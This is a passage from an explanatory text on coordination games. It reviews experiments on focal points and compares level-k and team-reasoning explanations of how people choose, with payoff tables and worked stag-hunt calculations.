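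But his results for heads and tails suggest a limit. When both players would win the same prize, 36 of 42 people chose heads. When heads would pay one player $3 and the other $2, and tails the reverse, only 31 of 44 did. At these rates, two people would match about 75 per cent of the time in the first case and 58 per cent in the second. These were informal questions without real prizes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

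Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich examined the problem more carefully in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). Students in pairs each chose X or Y and earned money only if their choices matched. The table gives the two students' payoffs for matching on X. Matching on Y swapped those payoffs.

| Payoffs for X (player 1, player 2) | Player 1 chose X | Player 2 chose X | Chance of a match |
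|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

With a payoff difference of ten cents, the students did worse than they would have done by tossing coins. Most of them chose the letter that paid the other player more. When the difference was a dollar or more, most chose the letter that paid themselves more. In both cases, the two players tended to choose different letters.

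A level-k model can explain this reversal. Suppose most players are at level 1 and think there is a 52 per cent chance that the other player will choose the letter that pays that other player more. When the difference is ten cents, player 1 expects about $2.60 from X and $2.45 from Y, and so chooses X. When the difference is a dollar, player 1 still expects $2.60 from X but $2.88 from Y, and so chooses Y. Player 2 reasons in the same way and chooses the opposite letter in each case, so the two usually fail to match.

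Even a very famous label can fail to coordinate people's choices when payoffs differ slightly. The instructions in Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"* ask participants to imagine that they and a University of Chicago student are each choosing which of two Chicago skyscrapers to go to. About nine in ten people chose the Sears Tower over the AT&T Building when the imagined payoffs were equal, but only about half did when the payoffs differed by a dollar in a hundred.

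People might think harder about coordinating when more money is at stake. In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) had 288 students each choose once between pieces of paper marked A and B.

| Stakes | Chance of a match, equal payoffs | Chance of a match, unequal payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| £0.50, or £0.50 and £0.60 | 75% | 50% |
| £5, or £5 and £6 | 72% | 50% |
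| £15, or £15 and £18 | 96% | 50% |

High stakes helped the students coordinate only when the payoffs were equal. With unequal payoffs, they matched about as often as the mixed equilibrium predicts (49.6 per cent). But they didn't choose their own favourite letter more often than the other, so the level-k explanation that fits the Chicago data is less convincing here.

Focal points can still help people coordinate when their interests conflict. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) describes an experiment by Andrea Isoni and colleagues that presented similar games as a kind of silent bargaining. Conflict made matches less common, but people still did significantly better than chance. How an experimenter presents a game can therefore affect how well labels help players coordinate, even if the payoffs stay the same.

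### What should we do?

Looking for a rule that would work for both players, as Mehta and colleagues' students seem to have done, is difficult to describe as choosing a best reply. The theory of team reasoning, which Sugden and the economist Michael Bacharach developed from earlier work by the philosophers David Hodgson and Donald Regan, describes it more directly. A player who reasons as a member of a team goes through these steps:

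1. Ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what the other will do?"
2. Rank the joint strategies by how good they are for the players together.
3. If one joint strategy is best, do one's own part in it.

In Bacharach's version, the ranking treats the players alike and places an outcome higher if one player gets more and the other no less. In the stag hunt, the stag pair gives both hunters 4, more than either can get otherwise, so any such ranking puts it first. A hunter who reasons as part of a team therefore hunts the stag. A hunter who uses best-reply reasoning can conclude only that stag is the right choice if the other is likely to choose it, and hare if not.

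The theory also explains how players use labels. Suppose two players can choose between three boxes that each pay 10 for a match and one that pays 9. If both decide on "a 10", they will pick the same box only a third of the time, for an average payoff of 3.3. If both decide on "the 9", they are certain to match, so the 9 is better for the team. Similarly, when Bardsley and his co-authors asked people to match on Ford, Ferrari, Porsche or Jaguar, the most common choice was Ford, the only ordinary make on the list.

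Team reasoning can select an equilibrium, but it can also recommend a joint strategy that is not one. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the stag hunt, a hunter who catches hares while the other waits for the stag gets 5. The two together get 8 if both hunt the stag and at most 5 otherwise. If joint strategies are ranked by total payoff, team reasoning recommends that both hunt the stag, which the equilibrium concept excludes. Hofstadter reached the same recommendation by assuming that both players must think alike, whereas team reasoning reaches it by changing the question each player asks.

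### Does team reasoning assume what it should explain?

Critics object that team reasoning changes the players' aims. If hunters care about their joint success, their payoffs should include this, and ordinary game theory can then analyse the game. But a change of aims would not be enough. Suppose each hunter cares only about the total. Both then value the stag pair at 8, the hare pair at 4 and a mismatch at 3. The hare pair is still a strict equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to stag alone lowers the total from 4 to 3. Stag is now the better choice if the other hunter chooses it with probability above 1/6, rather than 2/3. But a hunter who thinks only in terms of best replies still has to know what the other will do. Team reasoning removes this need because the hunters evaluate both choices together.

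A more serious objection is that it assumes the trust it should explain. A hunter who reasons as part of a team may have a partner who does not, and will then wait for the stag alone. Bacharach allowed for this by letting each player reason as part of the team only with some probability w. Suppose that otherwise they hunt hares, and that the team wants the highest total payoff. If team reasoners hunt the stag, the expected total is

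8w² + 3 × 2w(1 − w) + 4(1 − w)² = 4 − 2w + 6w²,

compared with 4 if they hunt hares. Stag is therefore better for the team if w is above 1/3. A hunter who considers only their own payoff needs w to be above 2/3. If w is 1/2, hunting the stag raises the expected total from 4 to 4.5, although a hunter acting alone would do better with hares.

So some trust is still necessary, but less of it, and of a different kind. A hunter needs to believe that the other is likely to think as part of a team, but doesn't need a prior belief about what the other will do in this game. People can learn how likely others are to think this way from how they behave in quite different situations. This is a good reply to the charge of circularity, but it doesn't explain why two strangers would think of themselves as a team. Faillo and colleagues note that theorists expect this only under certain conditions, such as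 when the players' payoffs tend to rise and fall together.

The calculation may also help explain why people often stop choosing stag. Nearly everyone ended up choosing hare in the Brown University game with the same basin of attraction as the standard stag hunt. In that game, a team would do better by hunting the stag only if w were above 0.6.

### Team reasoning against level-k

In simple games, team reasoning and level-k often predict the same choice. If two players can match on 10 or on 9, a team chooses 10, but so does a level-1 player, who expects the other to choose at random. Bardsley and his co-authors therefore used games where the predictions differ. In one, four options pay 10 and one pays 9. A team picks the 9, while a level-1 player picks a 10, which is worth 2 on average against a random choice, compared with 1.8 for the 9.

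Large majorities picked the 9 in the Amsterdam experiment, but people in the Nottingham experiment chose all the options about equally often, which neither theory predicts. The difference may come from the other tasks in each experiment. The Amsterdam tasks included questions where the odd one out was the obvious answer, which may have led people to see the 9 in the same way.

Bardsley and Ule tested a different game with 44 people in Amsterdam. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If they match, both win that number, and if not, both lose the larger of the two. Players who reason as a team choose 10. Against an opponent who chooses at random, the best choices are 2 and 3, which lose 5.2 on average, while 10 loses 8. Of the participants, 64 per cent chose 10 and 7 per cent chose 2 or 3. When people knew that a computer was choosing at random for their partner, only 14 per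 cent chose 10, so most of those who chose 10 in the original game had not done so merely because they liked the number.

A second experiment changed the payoffs so that the best number for the team was 7, 8 or 5, and finding it took some arithmetic. About half of the people still chose it each time. This is strong evidence against the idea that people coordinate by choosing the best reply to a partner who picks at random. It is weaker evidence that they would trust each other in a stag hunt, because this game has no safe option. A player who cautiously chooses 1 still loses 10 if the other chooses 10.

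*Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose, 2008) also offered experimental evidence for team reasoning. Faillo and colleagues accept that there is some evidence, but think many of the subjects chose at random or ignored the other player's incentives, perhaps because the games were too complicated.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's experiments included games that favour each theory. Players had to choose the same slice of a three-slice pie, in which two slices were one colour and the third was another. When the two same-coloured slices paid (6, 5) and (5, 6) and the odd one paid (5, 5), 90 per cent chose the odd one, as a team would. When the odd slice paid (7, 5) instead, which was even better for the team, only 29 per cent chose it.

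Faillo and colleagues tested possible reasons for this with eighteen games in which players chose one of three circles. Neither theory succeeded in all of them. People were more likely to choose the team's best option when it paid the players more equally than the alternatives did, and less likely when both alternatives would have paid each player more. To choose it in the second case, players have to see that two equally attractive options are hard to tell apart. This thought may be rare, since very few messages mentioned it in an experiment by Jonas van Elten and Stefan Penczynski that asked players to send each other written advice.
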